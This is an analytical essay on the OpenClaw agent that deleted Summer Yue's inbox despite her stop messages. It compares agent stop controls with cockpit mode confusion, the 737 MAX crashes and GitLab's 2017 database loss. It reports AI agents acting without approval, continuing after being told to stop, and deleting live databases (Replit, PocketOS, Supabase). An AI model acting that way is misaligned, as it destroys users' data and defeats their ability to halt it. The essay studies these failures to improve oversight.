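In late February 2026 an AI agent began deleting email from Summer Yue's personal inbox. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was on and shut it down. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She called the episode a "rookie mistake".

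The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines, connect to their accounts and instruct through chat apps. Crane and Grigorev could not see the backups that rescued them. Yue probably had a working stop control on her phone the whole time, but sent a message that differed by one word from the command that would have triggered it.

### What Yue typed

Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had worked well. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

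Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced Yue's posts on his blog, describes a screenshot of what followed. The agent showed each command in the chat as it ran. It described one command in a comment as the "nuclear option" and proposed to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on and told the agent to describe what it was doing. The agent kept running commands despite her messages to stop: "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

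"I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards. She ran to her Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted the agent. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The loss may not have been permanent, because the agent's comment was about moving messages to the trash, and Gmail keeps deleted messages there for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the agent only moved the emails to the trash, Yue could have restored them during that time, though it is unclear whether she did.

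Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Yue. Krebs on Security (2026) and other outlets retold her posts and screenshots, so their articles add little evidence.

### Whether the agent lost her instruction

Yue said the agent had forgotten that she wanted to approve its actions. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. For an email agent, that text includes the user's messages, the agent's own output and the emails it has read. When the window fills up, OpenClaw replaces older material with a summary, which developers call compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost in the process.

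This is probably right. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had given the instruction only in the chat, where compaction could remove it, and not in the memory file, which survives compaction. A summary that kept the task in her message but dropped the condition would produce roughly what she saw, and the agent's "keep list" suggests that it had retained other details of the job.

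But it is an inference, and an outsider would need to see the summary to confirm it. Another user on X suggested that OpenClaw's standing instructions had told it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Both explanations could be true, since an agent that has lost a restriction is more likely to act if it still has an instruction to take the initiative.

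The agent's apology doesn't show whether it still had the instruction when it deleted the emails. It wrote "I violated it" just after Yue told it that it had deleted her emails without approval, and a model can apologise for breaking a rule that it has only just read. The agent also said that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule. That should protect the rule from the next compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it.

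### A stop control disguised as a message

OpenClaw's software compared each incoming message with a short list of stop phrases before treating it as ordinary conversation. A match aborted the agent's run without involving the model, whereas in other agents a typed "stop" is usually only more text for the model to process.

OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list had six words when Yue was typing: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command `/stop` also worked. None of Yue's three messages matched, and even "stop!" would have failed, because the match had to be exact apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces.

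A stop message works only if the agent receives it, understands it and obeys. OpenClaw users entered both stop messages and a real stop control in the same text box, and the exact wording determined which one they got. According to Tom's Hardware, people told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" would have worked. Wang and colleagues correctly list the incident as an attempted stop that failed, but it is probably also an unused fallback, because the control was available and Yue didn't know about it. Nobody seems to have tested on her setup whether the control would have ended everything the agent had started.

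OpenClaw's developers responded within days. Their first change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a message. It also included a test to confirm that "do not do that" would still not trigger a stop. By version 2026.2.24, they had added that phrase too, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so all three of Yue's messages would now abort a run.

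The list has since grown to twenty English phrases, along with common ones in other languages, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. It includes neither "stop deleting my emails" nor "cancel". The developers have kept exact matching, presumably because a program that reacted to "stop" anywhere in a message would also abort when someone wrote "don't stop until you've finished". The longer list helps the next person who types what Yue typed, but it does less for someone who phrases the same order differently and can't tell from the chat window that the message went to the model.

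### Why the agent can receive a stop message too late

If a message doesn't match the list, a setting determines how OpenClaw handles it. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four options for messages that arrive while the agent is working. "Steer" passes the message to the model during the run. "Followup" and "collect" hold it until the run has ended. "Interrupt" aborts the run and starts again from the new message. Under "followup" and "collect", an instruction to stop therefore arrives too late to prevent damage done during that run.

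Steering became the default in version 2026.4.29, about two months after the incident, according to changelogs-info (2026). Earlier versions seem to have held messages until the end of the run. If Yue's copy did this, the model may not have read any of her messages while it was deleting her email, and so may not have ignored her repeated orders, as news reports said it did. Her settings aren't public, so this is only a possibility.

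Steering messages are also delayed, because OpenClaw delivers them only after the commands in the current step have finished, and it does not interrupt a command that is already running. If the agent has issued several commands in parallel, they all run, according to later OpenClaw documentation. A single command can delete one email or thousands. One of the comments in Yue's screenshot was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside one command, a steering message would have had to wait for the loop to finish.

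A message goes to one conversation, but the work may also be running elsewhere. By default, OpenClaw allows up to four main runs at once and eight by sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. The `/stop` command ends the sub-agents that the current run has started. Programs that the agent has left running in the background need a separate command, and the documented method is to ask the agent to issue it, so a user who has just stopped an agent because it didn't follow instructions has to rely on the same agent to end those programs.

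Even a stop message that arrives in time is only part of the text the model uses to decide what to do. The model may treat "do not do that" as an objection to its last command and try another way of clearing the inbox. If it does stop, a later compaction could still remove the message from the chat, as happened with the first instruction.

The table compares the ways of stopping an OpenClaw agent.

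| What the user does | What it depends on | What it halts |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message | The model receiving, understanding and obeying it | Whatever the model decides to stop |
| Sends `/stop` or an exact stop phrase | OpenClaw's software recognising the text | The current run, its queued follow-ups and its sub-agents |
| Asks the agent to kill a background program | The model obeying | That program |
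| Runs `openclaw gateway stop` on the computer | Access to the computer | The main OpenClaw process |
| Ends the processes on the computer, as Yue did | Access to the computer | Every process the user ends |

AllThings.How, a site of technical guides, warns that people often confuse the second and fourth rows when a run appears to hang. Yue could probably also have used her phone to cut off the agent's access in her Google account settings. But hundreds of emails were disappearing in a few minutes, and running to the computer may well have been faster.

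### How pilots lose track of the mode

Yue's trouble started before she typed anything, because she believed the agent was waiting for her approval when it was already acting. This mistake is called mode confusion. Most research on it comes from airliner cockpits, where the autopilot has many modes and a pilot who misjudges the current one can be surprised by what the plane does next.

The accident safety specialists cite most often is the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The pilots were trying to land while the autopilot was in the mode for breaking off a landing and climbing away. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration's conclusion that "conflicting actions" by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash.

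In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, like typing a password with caps lock on. On simple equipment, the mode changes only when the user changes it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that automation requires revising this old idea. A modern autopilot can change modes by itself, so the pilot has to track what the system is doing as well as remember which mode they selected.

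Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, in a simulator study published in 1994. They already knew from surveys, incident reports and observations of training that the system tended to behave differently from what pilots expected in certain situations. They built a simulated flight around such situations and watched whether the pilots could predict and follow what the system was doing. The pilots could operate it in ordinary conditions, but the planted events revealed gaps in their understanding that would matter when something unusual happened and time was short.

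That left open whether pilots overlooked the mode display or looked at it and misunderstood it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens used an eye tracker to investigate. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given when analysis of the data was just beginning, appears to describe the same study. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400. In a simulator for that aircraft, each flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in about an hour. Air traffic control changed the runway, altitude and speed along the way, so the pilots had to keep adjusting the automation. Three times, the researchers made the mode display show a false change to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards, they tested how well each pilot understood the system.

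The results, published in 2007, showed that the pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the display but didn't work out what it meant for the plane's behaviour. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it, and adds that people can also be aware of things they have not looked at directly. Eye movements alone would therefore have been weak evidence, so the performance data and the test of understanding matter.

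The study may overstate how often an airline crew would miss a change. The second pilot acted as an experimenter, so the pilot being tested had no ordinary colleague to catch mistakes. Watching speed and altitude is also sensible, since these show what the plane is doing.

### Why a person in the wrong mode doesn't look for the way back

Two features of cockpit automation make these errors more likely. One is the indirect change, in which a person alters one thing and the system alters another in response. In the 747 study, changing the runway also loosened an altitude restriction later in the route, from exactly 9,000 feet to 9,000 feet or above. A pilot who entered the new runway correctly could therefore be wrong about the altitude restriction without having edited it. Similarly, when Yue pointed the agent at a bigger inbox, she triggered compaction, which apparently removed her requirement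 for approval.

The other is weak feedback. Pilots select a mode on one panel, but a different display shows which mode is active, using short abbreviations such as "VNAV PTH". Mumaw lists this separation as a cause of poor monitoring. When a pilot presses a button, the click confirms the press but not which mode is active.

People use a fallback when they notice a problem, and a person who is wrong about the mode hasn't noticed one yet. The system is active, as expected, and the person explains its behaviour by the mode they believe it is in. When they can no longer explain the behaviour, they usually first try to find out what is going on. Yue asked for an explanation in her first message, and the title of Mumaw's talk is what pilots say in the same situation. The question is reasonable, but she spent the first minute asking it while the agent was free to continue.

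The mistaken belief can also lead to the wrong remedy. At Nagoya the crew tried to bring the plane down while the autopilot was set to climb. Yue wrote corrections to the agent, and she had reason to think it would follow them because it had followed her instructions for weeks. Mode confusion doesn't explain her whole delay, though. By 6:01 she knew the agent was doing something she had forbidden, but she still had to work out which words would stop it.

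### Agent modes that look alike

Pilots at least have a mode display that they can learn to check. For many agents, there is no reliable equivalent.

Whether an agent asks first or acts freely may depend on a sentence in the chat, as it did with OpenClaw and with Replit's code freeze. If the model loses or disregards that sentence, no indicator changes. OpenClaw also had approval settings that its software enforced. The notes for version 2026.2.24 mention one that appears to make it ask before running any program that is not on an approved list. But if the user has approved the email program so that the agent can read messages, the same approval might let it delete them.

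Planning and executing are hard to tell apart because both produce text. Yue had asked for suggestions about what to delete, and in a chat, a list of suggested deletions looks much like a list of actual ones. The commands in her screenshot were labeled to show that the agent was running them, but a user who was glancing at a phone and not expecting commands could easily mistake them for part of the plan.

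With staging and production, the mode is the environment a command is sent to. The same command can be routine in staging and destructive in production, and often the only difference is a name or an address. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. In the Supabase deletion, the agent specified the live database as the disposable "shadow" copy. In both cases the agent was confused about the mode, and the user had even less chance of noticing because nothing on screen showed the confusion before the command ran.

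### GitLab, 2017: the right command on the wrong server

The best-known deletion of this kind did not involve AI. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, wiped the company's main database, thinking it was the spare. Voss reconstructs the evening in *The Backup That Wasn't*.

GitLab ran two database servers. The primary served users, and the secondary kept a continuously updated copy. Heavy traffic that evening, possibly from spammers creating accounts, had put the secondary so far behind that the engineers needed to empty its data folder and refill it from scratch. At about 11:30 pm, after hours of work on the problem, one of them ran the deletion command in a window connected to the primary instead.

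The two windows looked identical except for the server name at the start of the line. The command, `rm -rf`, worked the same way on either machine, deleting a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The engineer noticed the name and stopped the command about two seconds later, but it had already deleted roughly 300 gigabytes.

Strictly speaking, the engineer mistook one server for another, whereas a confused pilot is wrong about the state of a single plane. In a terminal these errors differ little, because the window and keyboard stay the same while the effect of a command depends on which server is connected.

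The stop control worked, and the engineer used it about as fast as a person can, but there was no fresh backup. Someone about to wipe a primary database would normally make a copy, check that it worked and perhaps ask a colleague to watch. These precautions seem unnecessary for a secondary, because the primary has the data. The engineer had mistaken the primary for a secondary, and so had no apparent reason to take them. By the time the engineer realised the mistake, GitLab had only its earlier backups.

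Most of those were useless. The daily exports had been producing empty files for months because a script was still using an old version of the export program after a database upgrade. GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers or set up the continuous log needed to restore the database to a chosen moment. These fallbacks were broken or missing rather than unused. Voss counts five failed mechanisms, but one was the email alerts and another was the type of snapshot GitLab used to recover.

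The same engineer happened to have made that snapshot about six hours earlier to set up a test system. Copying it back over a slow connection took roughly eighteen hours. GitLab lost the changes users had made since the snapshot, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

The export script sent an email when something went wrong, but after an unrelated change to GitLab's email system, the receiving end rejected those messages. From then on, no email arrived whether the backup worked or failed, so the engineers had no reason to investigate. Similarly, the engineer with two matching windows had no reason to read the server's name again. Voss recommends a weekly test restore that reports success, so that a missing report would indicate a problem.

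### Where the comparison with pilots is weak

Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators and machines that perform fixed functions. People who use agents are often untrained and can assign them almost any task in ordinary language. The rate at which twenty 747 pilots missed mode changes is therefore not a sound estimate for people who use email agents.

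Agent users' lack of training probably makes the problem worse. If professional pilots who fly only one type of aircraft miss changes on a display designed to show them, someone who installed an agent last month is unlikely to do better. But an agent can show its commands and explain them in plain language, which is easier to follow than a cockpit abbreviation. Yue noticed something was wrong within minutes because the commands were visible.

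A bigger difference is that the agent has no fixed modes. An autopilot has a limited number of named modes, and engineers know exactly what each one does and what will cause it to change. "Ask me first" is an instruction that only the user thinks of as a mode. After compaction, the agent may have the whole instruction, none of it or a vaguer version, such as a note that the user prefers to be consulted. The agent may therefore not be in any definite mode, so a better display could not show one unless software outside the model enforced it.

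The remedies differ for the same reason. Mumaw wanted airlines to teach pilots a "simple but complete" model of the automation, because their training covered how to use each mode but neglected when and why. This makes sense for a 747, whose logic stays the same from one flight to the next. But OpenClaw changed the meaning of "STOP OPENCLAW" within days of Yue's post. Two months later it changed what happens to all other messages a user sends during a run, so what a user had learned in February about how it worked would have been wrong by May.

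Watching the results also protects an agent's user less than it protects a pilot. When a plane starts to drift from its altitude, the crew often has time to correct it. The first result GitLab's engineer could have noticed was the loss of data.

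## Boeing 737 MAX: one switch, three crews and the limits of procedural memory

In 2018 and 2019, three airline crews faced software that kept pushing their plane's nose down, and each had a pair of switches within reach that would stop it. The first crew used the switches and landed safely. The second did not, and all 189 people on board died. The third used them, then apparently turned the system back on, and all 157 people on board died.

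All three crews flew the Boeing 737 MAX 8, the first two in the same plane less than eight hours apart. Lemkin and Yue had no training in the fallbacks they needed, but airline pilots have to memorise the procedure that includes these switches, so the flights are evidence of how much training helps.

### How the pilots could stop the software

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose further when the plane was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

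Pilots had two electrical controls they could use against MCAS. The trim switches under their thumbs moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. The cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches. Pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

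The cutout switches are a stop control because they cut off the motor but leave the stabiliser wherever MCAS has put it. Trimming, which can move the stabiliser back, is closer to rollback.

### What the three crews did

Two official documents cover most of the events. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) on both Lion Air flights. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, compares what the pilots did on all three flights with what Boeing had expected them to do.

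| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 28, 2018 | October 29, 2018 | March 10, 2019 |
| Sensor error | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Thumb switches | Crew countered several nose-down movements | Captain countered more than 20, first officer did too little | Captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second |
| Cutout switches | Used, briefly reversed, used again | Not used | Used, apparently reversed about half a minute before impact |
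| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Just after Lion Air 043 took off from Denpasar, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning that a plane is about to stall. It shook for the rest of the flight, about 96 minutes. His speed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer.

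A third pilot, off duty in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the plane was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold back. The captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and moved the switches to cutout, more than two minutes after he radioed that the plane had an instrument failure. A few minutes later he moved them back to normal, but the problem returned almost at once. He cut off the motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

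The third pilot's role is disputed. In March 2019 the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the investigation, that he had diagnosed the fault and told the crew to cut power to the motor. KNKT's account, published seven months later, mentions his warning about the dive but attributes the diagnosis to the captain. Both accounts could be true, but the popular version, in which he told the crew which switches to use, depends on the newspaper's two unnamed sources. Even in KNKT's account he was useful, because he was free to watch where the plane was going while the captain looked for a checklist.

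After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. He did not report the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position. The engineer in Jakarta worked on the reported symptoms, considered the problem solved and released the plane.

**Lion Air 610.** The next morning's crew faced the same fault without a third pilot, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of the plane's recent problems. About a minute after take-off, the captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer didn't do them, and then had trouble finding the written checklist, although the index on the handbook's cover listed it. He began reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain's first request.

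That checklist could not have fixed the main problem. It also required the pilots to compare their speed readings in stable flight, which MCAS prevented, and to distrust a reading that was off by more than 20 knots, but theirs differed by about 15.

Meanwhile the captain kept the plane close to 5,000 feet by trimming the nose up each time MCAS pushed it down. He then asked the first officer to take over without telling him he had been doing this. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods and pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (46 kg) of force, which was not enough. The recording ended one minute after he took control.

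The captain's trimming may have made the cutout switches seem less necessary. It solved the immediate problem every time, but he had to repeat it so soon that he had little chance to think about the cause. An agent's user can do the same, correcting one bad action after another in the chat when disconnecting the agent would be safer.

By the time of Ethiopian 302, pilots had been told about the cutout switches again. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them in cutout for the rest of the flight. Soon after the Ethiopian crash, Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that you would expect every MAX pilot to know this by then.

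The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches. They discussed them and moved them to cutout during the second nose-down movement. But the captain had trimmed for only two seconds after the first movement, so the nose was still too low when they disconnected the trim motor. According to BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, he was pulling on the column with 80 pounds of force to keep the plane roughly level.

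The crew then found that trimming by hand did not work. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane soon exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. BEA explains that excess speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, possible only if the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew were probably trying to restore electric trim because they had no other way to raise the nose. The captain of Lion Air 043 had also moved the switches out of cutout, but his plane was under control and he had time to undo the mistake.

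Only Lion Air 610 is a clear case of an unused fallback by the definition used here. The Ethiopian 302 crew did use the stop control, but they used it before reversing the damage, and it disabled the easiest way to reverse it.

### What was faulty design

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, trim against it immediately and follow the memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. According to the NTSB, the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

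Boeing had tested the assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not have a shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. They had one clear problem to deal with, while the crews on the real flights were already dealing with several others when the stabiliser began to move.

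In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. It kept the hazard rating at "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". KNKT reports that pilots who tried the larger movement at low speed in the simulator rated it only "minor", though they presumably expected something to happen to the stabiliser.

Other design failures kept useful information from the crews and engineers. Pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when its two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thinks the captain of flight 043 would probably have reported the alert if he had seen it, and that his report would have led the engineers to the faulty sensor.

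Ethiopian and American investigators disagree about how much blame the Ethiopian crew should share. The Ethiopian investigators' final report of December 2022 names a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The American investigators also wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included. The Ethiopian report did not include their comments, so NTSB (2022) published them separately.

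BEA also criticised the crew's actions, starting before MCAS first acted. It says the crew did not complete the stall warning procedure or start the one for unreliable airspeed, and that the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot when he should have left it off. BEA faults the Ethiopian report for not examining how the crew's training and experience might explain these actions.

These positions can be reconciled. The faulty sensor reading and MCAS created the emergency, and the crew's actions then reduced their chance of surviving it. The NTSB's 2019 document cannot settle how much each contributed because, as the NTSB said when releasing it, the document does not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Lion Air 043 is weak evidence that the design was acceptable. That crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and the captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, but it still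 took them three nose-down movements to identify the problem.

### How practice builds a response, and ties it to a cue

People build procedural memory by first recalling each step and carrying it out deliberately. With repetition, the steps merge, and a familiar sight, sound or feeling can start the whole sequence. People no longer have to recite the steps, so they can respond quickly and think about other things.

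The disadvantage is that the response becomes tied to the cues present in training. Someone who can describe a procedure perfectly in a classroom may fail to start it in an emergency because the emergency doesn't look like the exercise.

MCAS did not look much like the exercise. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds at a time, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and then started again. Another system, called speed trim, also moves a 737's stabiliser automatically in normal flight. The captain of flight 043 seems to have thought that system was at fault, since he wrote afterwards that speed trim was "running to the wrong direction".

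KNKT found that training for pilots moving to the MAX had not covered the runaway procedure again, and that nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the nose-down movement to that procedure. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that relying on crews to carry out the memorised steps was "inappropriate".

### Surprise and competing alarms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether pilots can use what they have practised when they don't know it is coming. Eighteen airline pilots faced each of three emergencies from their compulsory regular training twice, once in the familiar form used in training and once unexpectedly. They responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

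The paper attributes this to training that had become predictable. Pilots who know which failures to expect in a session practise the response many times but rarely practise recognising the failure or choosing between procedures.

Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, found a similar effect with a skill that pilots had just practised. Twenty airline pilots rehearsed recovering from a stall in a simulator, then had to do it once when they expected the stall and once when they did not. When surprised, significantly more of them had trouble following parts of the procedure. A surprised person first has to work out what is happening, which takes time and attention that the procedure also needs. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difficulty, because the pilots had practised so recently.

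Both samples are small, and neither study tested a runaway stabiliser. The studies support the general point that good performance in an announced exercise is weak evidence of good performance in a real emergency, but they can't show that surprise caused the Lion Air crash.

The MAX crews also had several procedures to choose from. A shaking column calls for the stall procedure, in which the pilot lowers the nose. Airspeed readings that disagree call for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which the pilot sets a fixed nose angle and engine power. A runaway stabiliser calls for a third procedure, in which the pilot holds the column firmly and uses the cutout switches. One bad sensor produced the cues for all three, and the cue for a runaway stabiliser came last.

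Research cited by the NTSB indicates that several simultaneous alarms can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The NTSB compares the MAX crashes with that of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. French investigators found that the series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the fault or the right procedure.

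Under stress, pilots can also fall back on habits from ordinary flying. On Ethiopian 302, the captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, while his control column was still shaking from a false stall warning. Pilots engage the autopilot on almost every flight but seldom practise leaving it off during such a warning. BEA thinks his premature attempts may be a sign of rapidly growing stress, and that the crew probably never saw the messages that speed and altitude readings disagreed.

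### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills decline when people don't use them. The average loss was 0.1 standard deviations less than a day after training and 1.4 after more than a year. A loss of 1.4 would leave the average person scoring below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

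People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and skills that depend on speed better than those that depend on accuracy. They also retained more when the test conditions resembled the training. These findings are averages over very different tasks, so they can't predict how much a particular pilot or engineer will forget.

The Ethiopian crew's problem was different, because the airline had received the MCAS information only four months earlier. BEA criticized the airline for distributing it solely through an electronic document system, which could not confirm that pilots had read and understood it. Reading a bulletin can teach a pilot a fact, but it doesn't build procedural memory. The crew remembered the switches but still had difficulty with the trimming and thrust needed to make them effective.

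### People who supervise agents

No study has repeated these experiments with people who supervise AI agents, so applying their results to this group is an inference. Most agent users probably have no procedural memory to lose, because they have never restored a database or cut off an agent's access. Those who have may not have done so for years. Restoring data is a mental task that depends on accuracy, the kind of task that people in the meta-analysis forgot fastest.

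This matters more for stopping an agent than for repairing the damage. Crane and Grigorev had hours to look for a backup, which is enough time to follow written steps instead of relying on memory. Yue had a few minutes, and she spent them messaging the agent the way she normally did. That was her practised response, much as engaging the autopilot was the Ethiopian captain's.

Drills go out of date when the software changes, as Replit's rollback has since Lemkin used it. They also help only with what they include. An engineer who restores a test database on a fixed day each month practises the commands, but not recognising that a restore is needed. In a real incident, the first sign might be an empty page, a customer's complaint or an agent's report that everything went well. The evidence from Casner and colleagues suggests that some drills should begin with a sign like these and leave the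 engineer to work out what is wrong and how to respond.

A company that lists "the operator will stop the agent" among its safeguards makes the same kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce when they assess how pilots will respond. It also asked for better ways to test such assumptions and for systems that show pilots which action comes first. An equivalent test for an agent would be to break something in a test environment, let all the resulting error messages and agent explanations appear, and time how long an operator takes to cut off the agent's access.

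### Is a fallback that nobody practises a control?

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The paper concerns banks and other regulated firms in Britain that have handed important work to AI, and the main fallback it considers is manual working. Shelby calls that fallback "fictional" unless the firm still employs enough people who can do the job without the AI, and they do it often enough to stay capable.

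One of the paper's examples is a bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre in case the assistant fails. This fallback works only while the call centre has enough staff. If the assistant works well, the bank will be tempted to cut those staff, and the fallback will disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

Shelby argues from invented examples and does not count how many firms have fallbacks that exist only on paper, or compare how practised and unpractised teams perform. The skill-decay research supports the claim that competence fades, but it does not show that an unpractised fallback is worthless.

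The incidents described so far suggest that the need for rehearsal depends on how much skill the fallback requires. Lemkin seems to have got his database back without rehearsal because Replit's software did the difficult part. A call centre that has to take over thousands of conversations has no such help. Neither did the first officer of Lion Air 610, who had about a minute to learn how the captain had been using the thumb-operated trim switch.

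## Unstable landings and Knight Capital: when falling back looks worse than carrying on

In a go-around, pilots break off a landing, add power and climb away to try again. Airline pilots train for this, and most airlines require it when an approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast, too high or off course. Pilots still land from about 97% of unstable approaches.

On the 737 MAX, surprise and competing alarms made it hard for crews to tell which procedure they needed. A crew on an unstable approach has an easier problem, because the rules specify the fallback and the pilots already have their hands on the controls for it. The drawbacks of using the fallback often seem to put them off.

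### How often pilots go around

Most of the figures come from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a study for Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon about 3% of those. Of every 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 are unstable, and about one of those ends in a go-around.

Airlines set their own criteria. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues list eight typical ones in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. For instance, the plane should be no more than 5 knots below or 10 to 20 knots above its reference speed, and descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. Crews usually have to meet the criteria by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather.

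An approach therefore counts as unstable whether the plane is slightly too fast or dangerously fast. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, looked at the worst cases separately in *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022). In data from 2015 to 2018, pilots went around in 3% of unstable approaches overall and 16% of "egregious" ones. Pilots were more likely to go around when the approach was worse, but they still landed from about five in six of the worst approaches.

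The group also found that compliance varied a lot between airlines. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their own rate was close to 100%. Outsiders can't check these off-the-record claims, but if they are true, human nature doesn't limit compliance to 3%.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, which is probably too high. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share that a go-around would have prevented (83%), but according to their summary, the 83% comes from a study of runway excursions, in which a plane runs off the runway. Excursions are about a third of all accidents, so applying the 83% only to them gives about 27%, which is still a large share for one decision to prevent.

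### What pilots reported about their decisions

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. About half had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and the researchers chose at random which event each of these pilots would describe. This made it less likely that the go-around and landing groups differed simply because cautious pilots are more likely to go around.

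| What pilots rated | Scale | Described a go-around | Described an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 1–6 | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confidence in their ability to go around | 1–6 | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision | 1–4 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession influenced it | 1–4 | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| They made the right decision | 1–6 | 5.74 | 3.51 |

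The two groups differed greatly in how risky the approach seemed to them. They scored almost the same on confidence and company pressure, so those don't explain the landings. Pilots who landed tended to regret it, although most of the landings were uneventful.

Conversation in the cockpit may matter too. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

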